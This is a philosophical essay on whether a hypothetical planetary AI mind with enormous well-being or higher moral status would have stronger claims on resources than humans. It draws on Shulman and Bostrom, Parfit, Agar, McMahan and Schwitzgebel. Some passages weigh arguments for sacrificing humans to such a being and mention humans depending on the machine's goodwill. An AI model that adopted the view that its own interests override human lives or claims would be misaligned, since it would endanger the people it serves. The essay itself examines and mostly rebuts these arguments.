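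Tarsney and Thomas point out that other people could exploit average utilitarians. Total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy could create an astronomical number of bland, short-lived animals and send us the evidence. Average utilitarians in the Milky Way would then have to act much like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong objection, since almost anyone is open to some kind of exploitation.

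### A very unequal world

Egalitarians have a different reason to object to the planetary mind. If inequality is bad in itself, the machine's arrival makes the world worse in one respect, even though no human has lost anything.

One formula that Tarsney and Thomas discuss takes total well-being and subtracts a penalty for inequality. The penalty is the average gap between any two individuals, multiplied by the size of the population and by a constant below 1/2. The average gap rises from zero to about 10,000 when the planetary mind arrives. If the constant is 1/4, the penalty is then about 2 × 10¹³ and the value of the world is about 2.04 × 10¹³, still some fifty times its value without the machine. One more person with a well-being of 50 would add about 50 with or without the machine, because she would hardly change the existing inequality.

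But the same formula gives the planetary mind on its own a value of 4 × 10¹³, since a single individual can't be unequal to anyone. Adding humanity would then make the world worse, as it does on the average view. Parfit has a good answer. He grants that inequality is a bad feature of a world but denies that every way of avoiding it is an improvement. If people have lives worth living but are worse off than someone else, it would be better if they were as well off as the other, but not if they had never existed.

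According to the levelling-down objection, an even stronger view, such inequality isn't bad at all. If it were, reducing the planetary mind from 4 × 10¹³ to 50 would make the world better in one respect, even though it would harm the machine and help no human. Many people can't see how a change that benefits nobody could be even partly good. Parfit states a similar principle in his unfinished last essay, that an outcome can't be worse if it would be worse for no one.

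Egalitarians can reply that levelling down improves the world in one respect but not overall. Levelling the machine down would remove the whole inequality penalty, but the value of the world would still fall from 2.04 × 10¹³ to about 4 × 10¹¹. Tarsney and Thomas note more generally that, on a suitable measure of inequality, levelling down is never better, all things considered.

Egalitarians can also question the principle. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now or wait and have a different child with a better start in life. If she has the first child, and its life is worth living, the outcome seems worse even though it is arguably worse for no one, because the other child never exists. This example weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because the objector can limit the principle to cases in which the same individuals exist either way, and levelling down is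 such a case.

A person can also give priority to the worse off without thinking that inequality is bad. Rank-discounted views weight each individual's well-being by rank, with the most weight for the worst off. The planetary mind would enter at the top, so every human would keep the same weight. On these views, harming the machine would be less bad than harming someone worse off, but it would not be good in any way. These views aren't separable either, because adding one more human would push the machine up a rank and could reduce the weight of its vast well-being.

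Prioritarians avoid that problem by making the weight depend only on how well off the individual is. The value of a world is then Σf(w), where f rises more slowly as w increases. If f is the square root, humanity contributes about 5.7 × 10¹⁰ and the planetary mind only about 6.3 million, so humanity has about 99.99% of the world's value but only 1% of its well-being. The result changes if f flattens less sharply. For example, if f raises w to the power of 0.9, the planetary mind's share of the value is about 87%. With either function, a person whose well-being is 50 adds exactly as much value to the world with the planetary mind as without it.

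## The utility monster and its claim on resources

A theory of value doesn't by itself settle who should get the next loaf of bread, or whether the electricity that heats a woman's flat should go to the planetary mind instead.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. Utilitarians think we should produce as much utility, or well-being, as possible, and Nozick objected that they would seemingly have to let us all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". In *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a milder monster that gets vastly more pleasure from cookies than we do. If a cookie gives a person 1 unit of pleasure and the monster 100, a utilitarian gives it to the monster, and keeps giving the monster cookies as long as it would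 enjoy the next one more than anyone else would.

A utility monster's claim on resources depends on how much well-being it would gain from the next unit, not on how happy it already is. Suppose the planetary mind has a hundred times humanity's well-being but uses a thousand times as much electricity. It then gets only a tenth as much well-being from each unit as people do, and if the same is true of the next unit, a utilitarian would give that unit to people. A 99% share of all well-being therefore doesn't make the planetary mind a utility monster. It would have to be a super-beneficiary, which Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They avoid the word "monster" because it insults beings that may just have great needs or very good lives.

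### A life millions of times better

Parfit offers utilitarians a reply to Nozick. He imagines several billion people on starvation rations while the monster gets everything else. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve all that misery, so this distribution can be the best only if the monster's life is millions of times as good as any we know. Parfit compares the gap between such a life and that of the luckiest person we know to the gap between our lives at their best and the lives of oysters, if oysters are conscious at all. Since we can't imagine such a life even dimly, our horror at feeding the monster may not be good evidence against utilitarianism. But Parfit thinks even an impossible case can partly test a moral principle.

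The planetary mind in the running example has 800 billion times the well-being of one person, so it is even harder to imagine than Parfit's monster. Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds could reach superhuman well-being in several ways, some of which require only experiences we can imagine.

Subjective speed is the clearest way a digital mind could become a utility monster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than ours. At a million times human speed, it would live through 80 million subjective years in 80 calendar years. If each of those years were as good as an ordinary human year, its life would contain as much well-being as a million human lives, even if no moment of it were better than a pleasant afternoon. Parfit grants that we can imagine a vast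 number of modest lives, and he calls such a population another utility monster. A fast enough digital mind would have a similar amount of well-being in one life.

A mind spread over the whole planet could not easily speed itself up in this way. Light needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that delay would seem to last more than eighteen hours, and its two sides would be more like separate minds exchanging messages than parts of one mind.

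Another route is a wider hedonic range, the span from the worst pain to the greatest pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, but no meal or mating gains it nearly as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have favoured pains more intense than any pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could correct the imbalance and build minds whose best moments are as good as the worst torments are bad. This argument reasonably supports pleasures somewhat more intense than ours, but not pleasures millions of times as intense. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts that the greatest possible intensity varies between minds at all, because it is hard to explain what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's.

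People who think that well-being consists in getting what one wants might instead compare the strength of a machine's preferences with ours. Economists usually represent preferences with numbers that predict choices. Multiplying all of a machine's numbers by a million wouldn't change the choices they predict, so its choices alone can't show that it wants things more than we do. We could give every agent's preferences equal weight, but then a thermostat, if it has preferences, might count as much as a person. We could also weight preferences by bargaining power, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right". They have shown that superhuman preferences are hard to rule out, but not how to build a mind that has them.

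Easily satisfied preferences are simpler to design. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Judged by preference satisfaction, it might be very well off, but it already has what it wants, so it has no reason to ask for our resources.

Some philosophers think that friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better even apart from the pleasure they bring. A machine could pursue elaborate projects without getting discouraged, keep up more and deeper friendships than anyone can now, and be perfectly motivated to act morally from the start. Mathers replies that a good life may need a balance of these goods. People get bored with one pursuit and move on to another, but a machine that never tired of mathematics might never form friendships.

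### What a stronger claim changes

Shulman and Bostrom think super-beneficiaries would be a problem for non-utilitarians too. Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, such beings could have stronger claims to state aid, natural resources and other scarce goods, which would leave less for humans.

The machine's claim on resources doesn't imply that human lives would be worth less. Suppose a power station can either heat a woman's flat overnight or give the planetary mind an enormous amount of pleasure. Heating the flat now means giving up more, because the machine forgoes that pleasure, but the heat does the woman as much good as it ever did. Likewise, a family's cottage doesn't become a worse home when a developer offers a fortune for the land.

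On what Parfit (2016) calls the "Simple View", the woman's existence is good in itself as long as her life is worth living. A utilitarian who accepts this would count her death as a full loss, but might still let her die for a larger gain elsewhere.

Shulman and Bostrom say that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian who assumes that everyone complies would have to give them everything and let humanity perish when it was no longer useful. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) describe two opposite reactions to results like this, without taking a side. Some people might accept that human interests should rank far lower, while others might find the idea absurd enough to reject any principle that implies it.

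Parfit suggests that a monster this well off would be more like a god, and that we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it. People already deny other animals that equality. One reader of *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* commented that we are utility monsters to the animals on factory farms. Schwitzgebel replied that this would be true only if fried chicken gave us huge pleasure while the chickens suffered very dimly, and most utilitarians interested in food ethics don't see it that way. So most of the harm people do to chickens isn't a precedent for the planetary mind's claim, because the machine really would gain more than we lost.

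The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes that we have reason not to create such beings, because we would then owe them resources that people now enjoy. Anyone who thinks we have no duty to create happy lives can easily agree, but someone who thinks the absence of a wonderful life is a great loss has to weigh that loss against the harm to humans.

### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

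| Policy | For humans | For a total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | Best | Far worse than B |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | Worst | Best |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans | Perhaps 90% or more as good as A | About 99.99% as good as B |

The utilitarian column follows from simple arithmetic. If the machines' well-being rises in proportion to their resources, giving up 0.01% of their resources reduces their well-being by 0.01%.

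In today's world economy of very roughly $100 trillion a year, a 0.01% share for humans would be $10 billion, or a little over a dollar a year for each person, and nearly everyone would starve. But Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. The economy would have to be ten thousand times its present size for that share to equal what people have now.

A mind confined to the Earth might barely manage this. If it captured all the sunlight that reaches the planet, 0.01% of that would be about 17 trillion watts, slightly less than humanity uses now. But people would still need to grow food, and they would live roughly as they do today, which may be far below 90% of the best life that such wealth could buy.

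Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90%. He guesses that they are assuming diminishing returns, as when a tenth house does a person less good than the first. The size of economy required depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a person's well-being rises towards a ceiling according to the formula x ÷ (x + k), where x is her resources and k is the amount that gets her halfway. She reaches 90% of the ceiling when x is 9k, so an economy worth 90,000k per person would be large enough for policy C. But if well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, every doubling adds the same amount and there is no ceiling. The economy would then have to be 10⁴⁰ times the size at which human lives are only just worth living, which is far larger than any economy possible on Earth.

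The 90% therefore depends on there being something like a limit to how much extra resources can improve human lives. Mathers notes that Bostrom has elsewhere doubted this, because people might invent expensive new ways to be extremely happy.

Policy C can still be attractive if the true figure is lower. Suppose humans and machines have an even chance of winning a struggle for everything. Humans would do better to agree to C if it gave them more than half the benefit they would get from A, and the utilitarian would give up almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C partly for this reason and partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

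Keeping the agreement would be the hard part, because even after the super-beneficiaries had 99.99% of the resources, the remaining 0.01% would still produce more well-being if it went to them instead of humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to protect the arrangement, and compare humans to other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But a single planetary mind would have no others of its kind to outvote it, so humans would depend entirely on its continued desire to keep them around.

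### One large being or many small ones

Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one being outweighing us with many beings doing so together. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they list is that digital minds could copy themselves quickly and outnumber us. A city has more total well-being than a village, but its residents don't get more pleasure from a sandwich than villagers do. Similarly, a large population of digital minds might have most of the world's well-being without being any more efficient than people at turning resources into well-being, either individually or as a group.

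Mathers allows that the passage on copying may be in the wrong part of the paper. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish the two possibilities in their abstract, so the fault is probably more in the paper's organisation than in its argument. But several of Shulman and Bostrom's warnings apply only to large populations. If billions of digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, each payment might fall below what a human needs to live, and if those minds could vote, they would control the government. One planetary mind would add only one claimant and one vote to a population of 8 billion people.

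The planetary mind would get most of the money only if the state gave money to whoever would gain the most well-being from it. States don't generally do this. Mathers points out that many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair. A state could similarly pay humans more because they need more to survive.

Caviola and Saad (2025) also asked about individual super-beneficiaries in a survey reported in *Futures with Digital Minds*. The 67 participants, surveyed in February and March 2025, included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated what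 share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare.

The median answer was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%, but the most common answer was 0%. Some participants thought ten years was too short, or that companies would have little reason to build such minds. Others doubted that welfare would grow as fast as computing power, or that "1,000 times" a human's welfare meant anything. But some argued that a few such minds, if they existed, could account for nearly all digital welfare.

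These answers don't show how likely it is that super-beneficiaries are possible, since someone who expected the first one in the eleventh year would also have answered 0%. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. Even so, the typical respondent expected such minds to account for a small part of the total. The threshold was also far below the planetary mind's supposed well-being.

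### Adding claims within a life and between lives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls accused utilitarians of treating society as if it were a single person. Someone may sensibly endure a dentist's drill today to avoid toothache next year, because the same person gets the pain and the relief. If somebody else gets the relief, the person in pain has no compensation. Parfit quotes an unusually blunt example of the view Rawls opposed. In *The Technology of Happiness*, Mackay compares sentient beings to boilers and says that justice will choose the beings that turn resources into happiness most efficiently.

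Many philosophers have responded by limiting how far we may add up different people's claims. T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones during a World Cup match. Jones is getting painful electric shocks, and the staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they should help him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint remotely as strong as his.

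This reasoning would not protect people from a utility monster. Scanlon's case sets one large claim against many small ones, and in a conflict with the planetary mind, humans would have the small claims, like the viewers. Suppose each of 8 billion people will lose 0.001 units of well-being in a power cut unless the machine shuts down part of itself and loses 1 million units. A utilitarian would side with the humans because their losses add up to 8 million units, but someone who refuses to add up such tiny losses would side with the machine.

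Rawls's point about the dentist makes the problem worse. The machine's loss of 1 million might consist of a billion separate pleasures, each as small as a viewer's enjoyment of a goal. If they all belong to one subject, we can add them together for the same reason that a person can add up her own gains and losses, but the objection to adding losses across different subjects still applies to the 8 billion humans. Respect for the separateness of persons can therefore favour a huge mind simply because all its pleasures belong to one subject.

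Alex Voorhoeve's view is more flexible, since it lets us add up smaller claims if they are strong enough to be relevant to the largest one. To test this, we ask whether a person could permissibly satisfy her own claim instead of a stranger's larger one. Nobody could insist on watching football while Jones suffered, but someone could surely save her own life instead of giving a machine a million units of pleasure. So if human lives were at stake, we could add them together. But 8 billion lives at 50 units each come to 4 × 10¹¹, so if well-being were all that counted, the machine's claim would still outweigh theirs whenever it stood to lose more than that.

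Voorhoeve thinks that the strength of a claim also depends on how badly off the claimant is, which protects humans much more. Suppose we value well-being by its square root, as in the prioritarian example. An extra unit for a person at 50 then counts about 900,000 times as much as an extra unit for the planetary mind, so the machine has the stronger claim only if it gains more than 900,000 times as much well-being from the same resources. With a power of 0.9 instead, the factor is only about 15. In either case, humans would lose this protection if the planetary mind were miserable, because it would then be both the worst off and the most affected.

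Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post was more afraid of a "utility rock", which would need an enormous number of cookies to gain even a little. A utilitarian would give it nothing. But if the rock were the worst-off being in the world, someone who always gave priority to the worst off would have to keep feeding it.

Rawls also gave priority to the worst off, but he measured how well off people were mainly by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth. By that standard, neither a super-beneficiary nor a utility rock gets a larger share because of what happens in its mind. This is probably the best Rawlsian defence against a greedy machine. Amartya Sen objected that the same standard overlooks a disabled person who needs more income than others to live equally well. Anyone who wants to help her but refuse the machine has to explain why a need counts for more than an opportunity for bliss.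 Giving need more weight seems defensible, since she needs a wheelchair to do what most people already can, whereas the machine is already extraordinarily well off.

John Taurek went further than any of these philosophers in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines that David owns a drug and needs all of it to survive, while five strangers could each survive on a fifth. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug, and that anyone else who owned it may give it to David. He denies that five deaths are worse than one apart from anyone's point of view. On similar grounds, a woman could justifiably keep her heating on, however much the machine would enjoy the electricity.

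But this makes it hard to see why the number of people affected should ever matter. Parfit, arguing against a different theory, imagines one hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million suffer equally badly for fifty years minus a day. The second is clearly worse, although each person in it suffers slightly less. Wanting to keep our electricity is a weak reason to deny that.

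### What rights add

Nozick's own answer to the monster was that people have rights. *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Reason's review of his book, quotes his claim that people lead separate lives and "so no one may be sacrificed for others". If a woman has a right to her food, the monster isn't entitled to it just because it would enjoy it more.

Rights protect people better than limits on aggregation do, because they prevent the planetary mind from taking everything simply by using resources more efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom agree that, on many rights-based theories, people may give their own goods to super-beneficiaries but are not required to, and they may not give away anyone else's.

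Much then depends on who owns what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes Nozick's view as a theory of natural rights with an associated doctrine of acquired property rights. The planetary mind could acquire property too. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from digital minds might push wages below what humans need to live on. People with nothing else to sell might then sell their land, and the machine could end up owning most of the Earth without stealing any of it. Nozick limits such acquisitions by saying, for example, that nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for a drink. This limit might save people from dying of thirst, but it wouldn't guarantee them anything like their present lives.

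Property rights also don't settle who should get things that nobody yet owns, such as minerals on the sea floor, or how a state should spend its aid budget. Humans and the machine would still have competing claims to these, and the machine's greater efficiency might count in its favour.

Schwitzgebel also notes that we can give everyone equal rights only if we can count individuals, and a digital mind might be able to divide and merge at will. A planetary mind could split into a million individuals on the morning of an election, claim a vote and a share of resources for each, and merge again by evening. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. But Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, points out that some copies might want to go on living separately. If they all had to share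 one income, they would be poor unless they merged, and merging might be like death for them. The supposed planetary mind is unified and might never split, but "one mind, one vote" would not mean much unless that unity were stable.

### Haydn, the oyster and the pleasure machine

A different defence starts from the kind of well-being the monster has. Critics have long said that hedonism, which equates well-being with pleasure, is a philosophy fit for pigs. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, lists this among the three objections that have left the theory with few supporters. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher than others. He thought that people who know both kinds would not give up the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination for any amount of a pig's pleasures.

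In *The Nature of Existence*, J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature like an oyster, with hardly any consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that if its life lasted long enough, it would have more value than any human life. He knew many moralists would find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it.

Roger Crisp presented the idea as a choice in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to be 77, or the life of an oyster, which has only the mildest pleasure but lasts as long as the soul likes. Suppose Haydn's life is worth 100 and each year of the oyster's life is worth 0.001. By simple addition, the oyster's life equals Haydn's in value after 100,000 years. Most people would still choose Haydn's life, even if the oyster's lasted a billion years.

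If some kinds of pleasure are worth more than any amount of others, humans have an answer to one sort of planetary mind. Schwitzgebel imagines a planet-sized "orgasmatron" that feels the equivalent of 10³⁰ human orgasms every second but has no higher thought. A hedonist who only adds up pleasure would have to rank one second of this above all of human history. Mill could reply that its pleasure is of a low kind, like an oyster's, and that no amount of it is worth as much as friendship, music or understanding.

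A standard argument against Mill's reply uses a series of lives that starts with Haydn's and ends with the oyster's. Each life is slightly less rich than the one before but a thousand times as long. It seems reasonable to prefer the longer life at every step, but this eventually means preferring the oyster's life to Haydn's. Mill's defenders have to say that at some point a tiny loss of richness outweighs any gain in length, and it is hard to say where. McTaggart's defenders can add that people are bad at imagining a billion years, so their preference for Haydn's life may be unreliable. However, many people who fully understand the arithmetic still prefer Haydn's life.

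Even if Mill is right, his view would protect us only from a machine that doesn't think. Schwitzgebel also imagines an AI system capable of achievements and relationships that we can no more conceive of than a sea turtle can conceive of cryptocurrency. Compared with that system's pleasures, even Haydn's might count as lower. If higher pleasures outrank any amount of lower ones, all human experience combined would then rank below a little of the machine's. Simple addition would be better for humanity, since it gave humanity about 1% of the total.

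Even if human love and understanding are already of the highest kind, and the machine could only have more of them, the machine would still come out ahead, because the comparison would again be about quantity.

Mill's test would be hard to apply to human and machine pleasures. It relies on the judgment of people who have known both kinds of pleasure, and no human could know the machine's. The machine might know human pleasures, but it would have a stake in the result. If it had never had a body, it might not even know what it is like to eat when hungry.

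Crisp's soul is choosing a life for itself, which is different from deciding who should get resources. Haydn's pleasures may be higher than those of a hungry man eating soup, but a town that can fund only one of them should open a soup kitchen rather than commission a quartet, because the man needs the soup to live and Haydn can do without another commission. Similarly, people who think the planetary mind has the finest experiences on Earth can still hold that it can do without its next kilowatt-hour when others need the power to live.

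## A being with higher moral status than a person

A utility monster, or super-beneficiary, has a strong claim on electricity because it would gain so much from using it. A being with higher moral status than a person would have a stronger claim than the person, even if both would gain equally. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-patient. A planetary mind could be a super-patient without being a super-beneficiary.

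Suppose a woman and a planetary machine mind are in equally intense pain that will last an hour and leave no after-effects, and an engineer has time to help only one of them. The machine would have a stronger interest in relief if its pain were worse, but the pains are equal, so anyone who thinks the engineer must help the machine has to say that the same pain counts for more because of whose pain it is.

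In *How to Count Animals* (2019), Shelly Kagan treats moral status as a multiplier. McMahan (2021) illustrates this in *Suffering and Moral Status* with an animal that has half the status of a person. If each suffers by 10 units, the person's pain makes the outcome worse by 10 and the animal's by only 5. If a person's status is 1 and the planetary mind's were 3, the same pain in the planetary mind would make the outcome worse by 30. The multiplier would also apply to the machine's gains from electricity. If it got 100 times as much well-being as a person from the next kilowatt-hour, its claim would be 300 times as strong.

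### Pain and killing

To show that status can affect how much pain matters, McMahan imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or expectations. If it ceased to exist and an exact duplicate took over its pleasant experiences, nothing would be lost. McMahan finds it hard to believe that its pain matters as much as an equal pain in a person, because the creature is little more than the place where the pain happens. If a person's status doubles the weight of her pain, a pain of 90 counts as 180, and we should relieve it before the creature's pain of 100.

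This is a reason to distinguish between a being with a self and a being with almost none. It gives much less support to the claim that one being with a self can have higher moral status than another, and the woman in the engineer's case already has memories, plans and a view of her own future.

Comparisons between more similar beings give the idea less support. Peter Singer holds that "pain is pain", whoever has it. McMahan recalls having kidney stones, which hurt so much that he could hardly think, and supposes that a dog or a chimpanzee could have almost the same experience. He imagines that a stranger can help only him or the animal and tosses a coin, which the animal wins. McMahan could complain that people should favour one another, or that the pain was keeping him from more worthwhile things than it was keeping the animal from. But he doubts that he could honestly complain that the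 stranger should have chosen him for his higher status.

He still leans towards thinking an animal's pain matters less than a person's, because most people think status affects how wrong it is to kill, and he sees no deep difference between reasons against killing and reasons against causing pain. But he finds it hard to believe that the animal's pain matters *much* less. If the gap in status between a chimpanzee and a person makes so little difference to how much the pain of a kidney stone matters, the gap between a person and a planetary mind might not make much difference either.

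Status seems to matter more when a life is at stake. In another of McMahan's cases, a 20-year-old needs an organ within twelve hours. Surgeons could take it from a young pig with ten years to live or from a dying man who has a few days left and refuses to give it. McMahan thinks they should kill the pig, even though it would lose more good life than the man would. If a planetary mind's moral status were as far above a person's as a person's is above a pig's, it could be right to kill a healthy young woman to keep the machine running for one more week. Few people would accept that, which may mean that the machine could not have such a status, or only that people dislike being the ones with lower status.

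### One line or several

People usually suppose that ordinary adult humans all have the same moral status, which *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* calls "full moral status". Yet people differ in how well they reason, how deeply they feel and how good they are at friendship. John Rawls used the idea of a range property to explain how equality could rest on unequal abilities. Being inside a circle is a range property, because a point near the centre is no more inside the circle than one near the edge. Likewise, a person who can understand and act on principles of justice has the same standing as someone who does so better.

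In a 2009 paper, Allen Buchanan used a threshold of this kind to argue that technology could enhance people's powers but not their moral status. Agar (2012) sets out and disputes his reasoning in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. Buchanan holds that persons have their status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. Everyone with this capacity has the same status, however well they exercise it. Improving the capacity would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

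The argument assumes that no improvement, however great, could raise a being's moral status above a person's, which is doubtful. The main evidence for this assumption is that actual people are equals, but all of them fall within the human range. Agar borrows a distinction from Thomas Douglas between strong thresholds, beyond which improvement never affects status, and weak ones, beyond which only a large improvement does. For example, a language school may put everyone with moderately good Spanish in the intermediate class and treat them alike, but still have an advanced class. In Rawls's terms, we can draw a smaller circle inside the first. The idea of a range property explains why the people inside a range are equal, but not why there should be only one range.

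Buchanan also thinks that persons are inviolable, and it is hard to see how any being could be more than inviolable. Agar reports McMahan's answer that inviolability comes in degrees. For example, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if this saves at least 10,000 others. A being whom we may not kill even to save 10,000 people would then be more inviolable than a person. This explains what a higher status could be, but it doesn't show that any being could have it.

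McMahan also finds it difficult to defend a threshold at the human level. If status depends on psychological capacities, which develop gradually, it seems odd for status to jump suddenly. Every adult was once a fetus with a simpler mind than a grown dog's, and there was no week in which she changed from having an animal's status to having a person's. Our ancestors' minds also evolved gradually. A defender of the threshold can reply that gradual changes often produce clear differences, as when night turns into day. But she then has to account for the stage in between, like dawn. If a child has an intermediate status for several years, status comes in degrees.

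Some people also fall below the capacity threshold, which seems wrong. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan considers human beings whose cognitive capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. Most people think it would be wrong to kill such a person for her organs but permissible to kill a chimpanzee for the same purpose, even though no threshold of capacity can separate the two.

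According to Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Kagan thinks a severely disabled human has a higher moral status than an animal with similar faculties because she came so close to having typical human ones. Others say she has that status simply because she is human. On either view, status doesn't depend only on a being's actual capacities, so the planetary mind's greater capacities might not give it a higher status than ours.

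### Agar's fourth rank

Agar thinks there are probably moral statuses higher than ours. Rocks have zero status, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. These three statuses all fall within the small range of minds we know, but practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit, so he finds it unlikely that there are no further statuses beyond that range. He compares this with the search for life on other planets, which has only one known inhabited planet to go on, while he has three known statuses.

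Three is still a small number, and an unlimited range need not contain more of what we find near its beginning. The whole numbers go on forever, for example, but the only even prime is 2. Each step that Agar lists also involves a new capacity. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can hold one another accountable. The series therefore gives little reason to think that getting better at reasoning would eventually produce another step.

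Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what a higher moral status would require. Agar replies that we should expect this if higher status requires a form of reasoning beyond us. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps with pencil and paper. In the same way, if we understood the reasoning that made a being more than a person, we could do some of it ourselves, and we would have the higher status too.

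He concludes that we should defer to sincere beings with greater cognitive powers, just as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But mathematicians can offer a short proof for others to check, and they gain nothing from the answer. A planetary mind would be judging its own rank, for reasons that no human could follow. Sincerity wouldn't remove the worry, since aristocrats have sincerely believed in their own superiority. People also have an interest in denying that anything could outrank them, and how much we would dislike ranking below a machine isn't evidence either way.

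### Three paths to superhuman standing

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human.

The simplest way for a being to have higher moral status than a person is to have much more of something that already matters. For classical utilitarians this is the capacity for pleasure and pain, and for followers of Kant it is rationality. Others value the ability to flourish through close friendship, productive work, creative play and imaginative thought. A machine might surpass us in all of these.

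Schwitzgebel notes that we don't think people with intense joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than calm people, or that the best reasoners and most creative playmates deserve more than everyone else. Each theory therefore seems to need a threshold above which everyone is equal, and a machine far above it might be our equal too. He sees this as a problem, though it may also be an attraction. He suggests that the machine might avoid it by having so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference became one of kind, or that it might deserve more weight in practice without having a higher formal status. Utilitarians already reason in the second way when they put humans before mice because humans can have richer experiences.

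A being might instead have higher moral status because it has a capacity we can't conceive of. Sea turtles can feel pleasure and pain, but they can't consider ethical norms and try to follow them. If humans have higher status because they can do both, some further capacity, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, might raise another being above humans. Someone who thinks only one thing, such as the capacity for pleasure, gives a being moral status can reject this possibility. But anyone who accepts two or more grounds for moral status has no clear reason to think humans have them all.

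Schwitzgebel admits he can present this idea only in the abstract. He is right that we can't rule it out, but we can't use it to decide how to act. If a planetary mind announced that it had Z, we couldn't tell whether the claim was true or, if it was, whether Z mattered morally. Humans might equally have a valuable capacity that the machine lacked and could not conceive of.

The remaining path to higher moral status doesn't require any individual to be superior. Schwitzgebel finds it attractive to give every person one point in the moral calculus, but if minds can divide and merge, it is as hard to decide how many points they should get as how many votes. A "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies might deserve as much consideration as one person, a hundred people or some number in between, and there may be no correct answer. We might treat it as one person for some purposes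 and give it more weight for others, which Schwitzgebel regards as a partly superhuman standing.

He also imagines a massive entity, or a cluster of overlapping ones, with the total capacity and activity of several humans. It is only partly unified and doesn't divide neatly into humanlike parts. We could roughly estimate how many humans it amounts to and give it as much consideration as that many people. Or we could treat it as a single complex being whose interests deserve much more weight than those of one ordinary human.

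We can count the planetary mind as one being as long as it stays unified. Its enormous well-being gives it more of what matters, but this alone doesn't raise its moral status above ours. It would also need to differ from us in kind or have some property we don't know of, and neither follows from its size.

If communication delays made the planetary mind less unified than supposed, it might be more like the massive entity. If we then counted persons by their capacity for well-being, the machine in the running example would count as 800 billion people, a hundred times the human population, but no part of it would have a higher moral status than any human.

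### Losing first place

If the planetary mind did have a higher moral status than a person, human status might fall, or humans might only stop having the highest status. These two outcomes are easy to confuse on the multiplier view. If the machine has a status of 3 and a person has 1, we could equally say that the machine has 1 and a person has a third. Human pain sounds less important in the second description, but the ratio is the same.

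On this view, people no longer have the highest moral status once the planetary mind exists, but they keep the status they had. If a dog had half a person's status before, it still has half afterwards. Nothing about a woman or her dog has changed, and her pain still counts for twice as much as an equal pain in the dog.

Agar thinks they could lose more than that. At present, researchers may not kill one person to make a medical discovery, even if it would greatly benefit many others. This might be because she is capable of practical reason, which would remain true after the planetary mind arrived. But it might instead be because nobody involved has a higher status than she does, in which case the machine's existence would remove her protection. We could then face what Agar calls "supreme opportunities", in which it is permissible to sacrifice people to benefit a higher being, not only to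 prevent a catastrophe.

Agar favours the explanation that humans are protected because they have the highest moral status. His evidence is that we feed carrots to rabbits and carry out painful, lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. But a carrot feels nothing, and a monkey can't hold anyone accountable, so these examples fit the other explanation just as well. Neither example involves sacrificing a being that can reason about right and wrong, which is the case in dispute. People who think the monkey experiments are wrong will also not accept his evidence.

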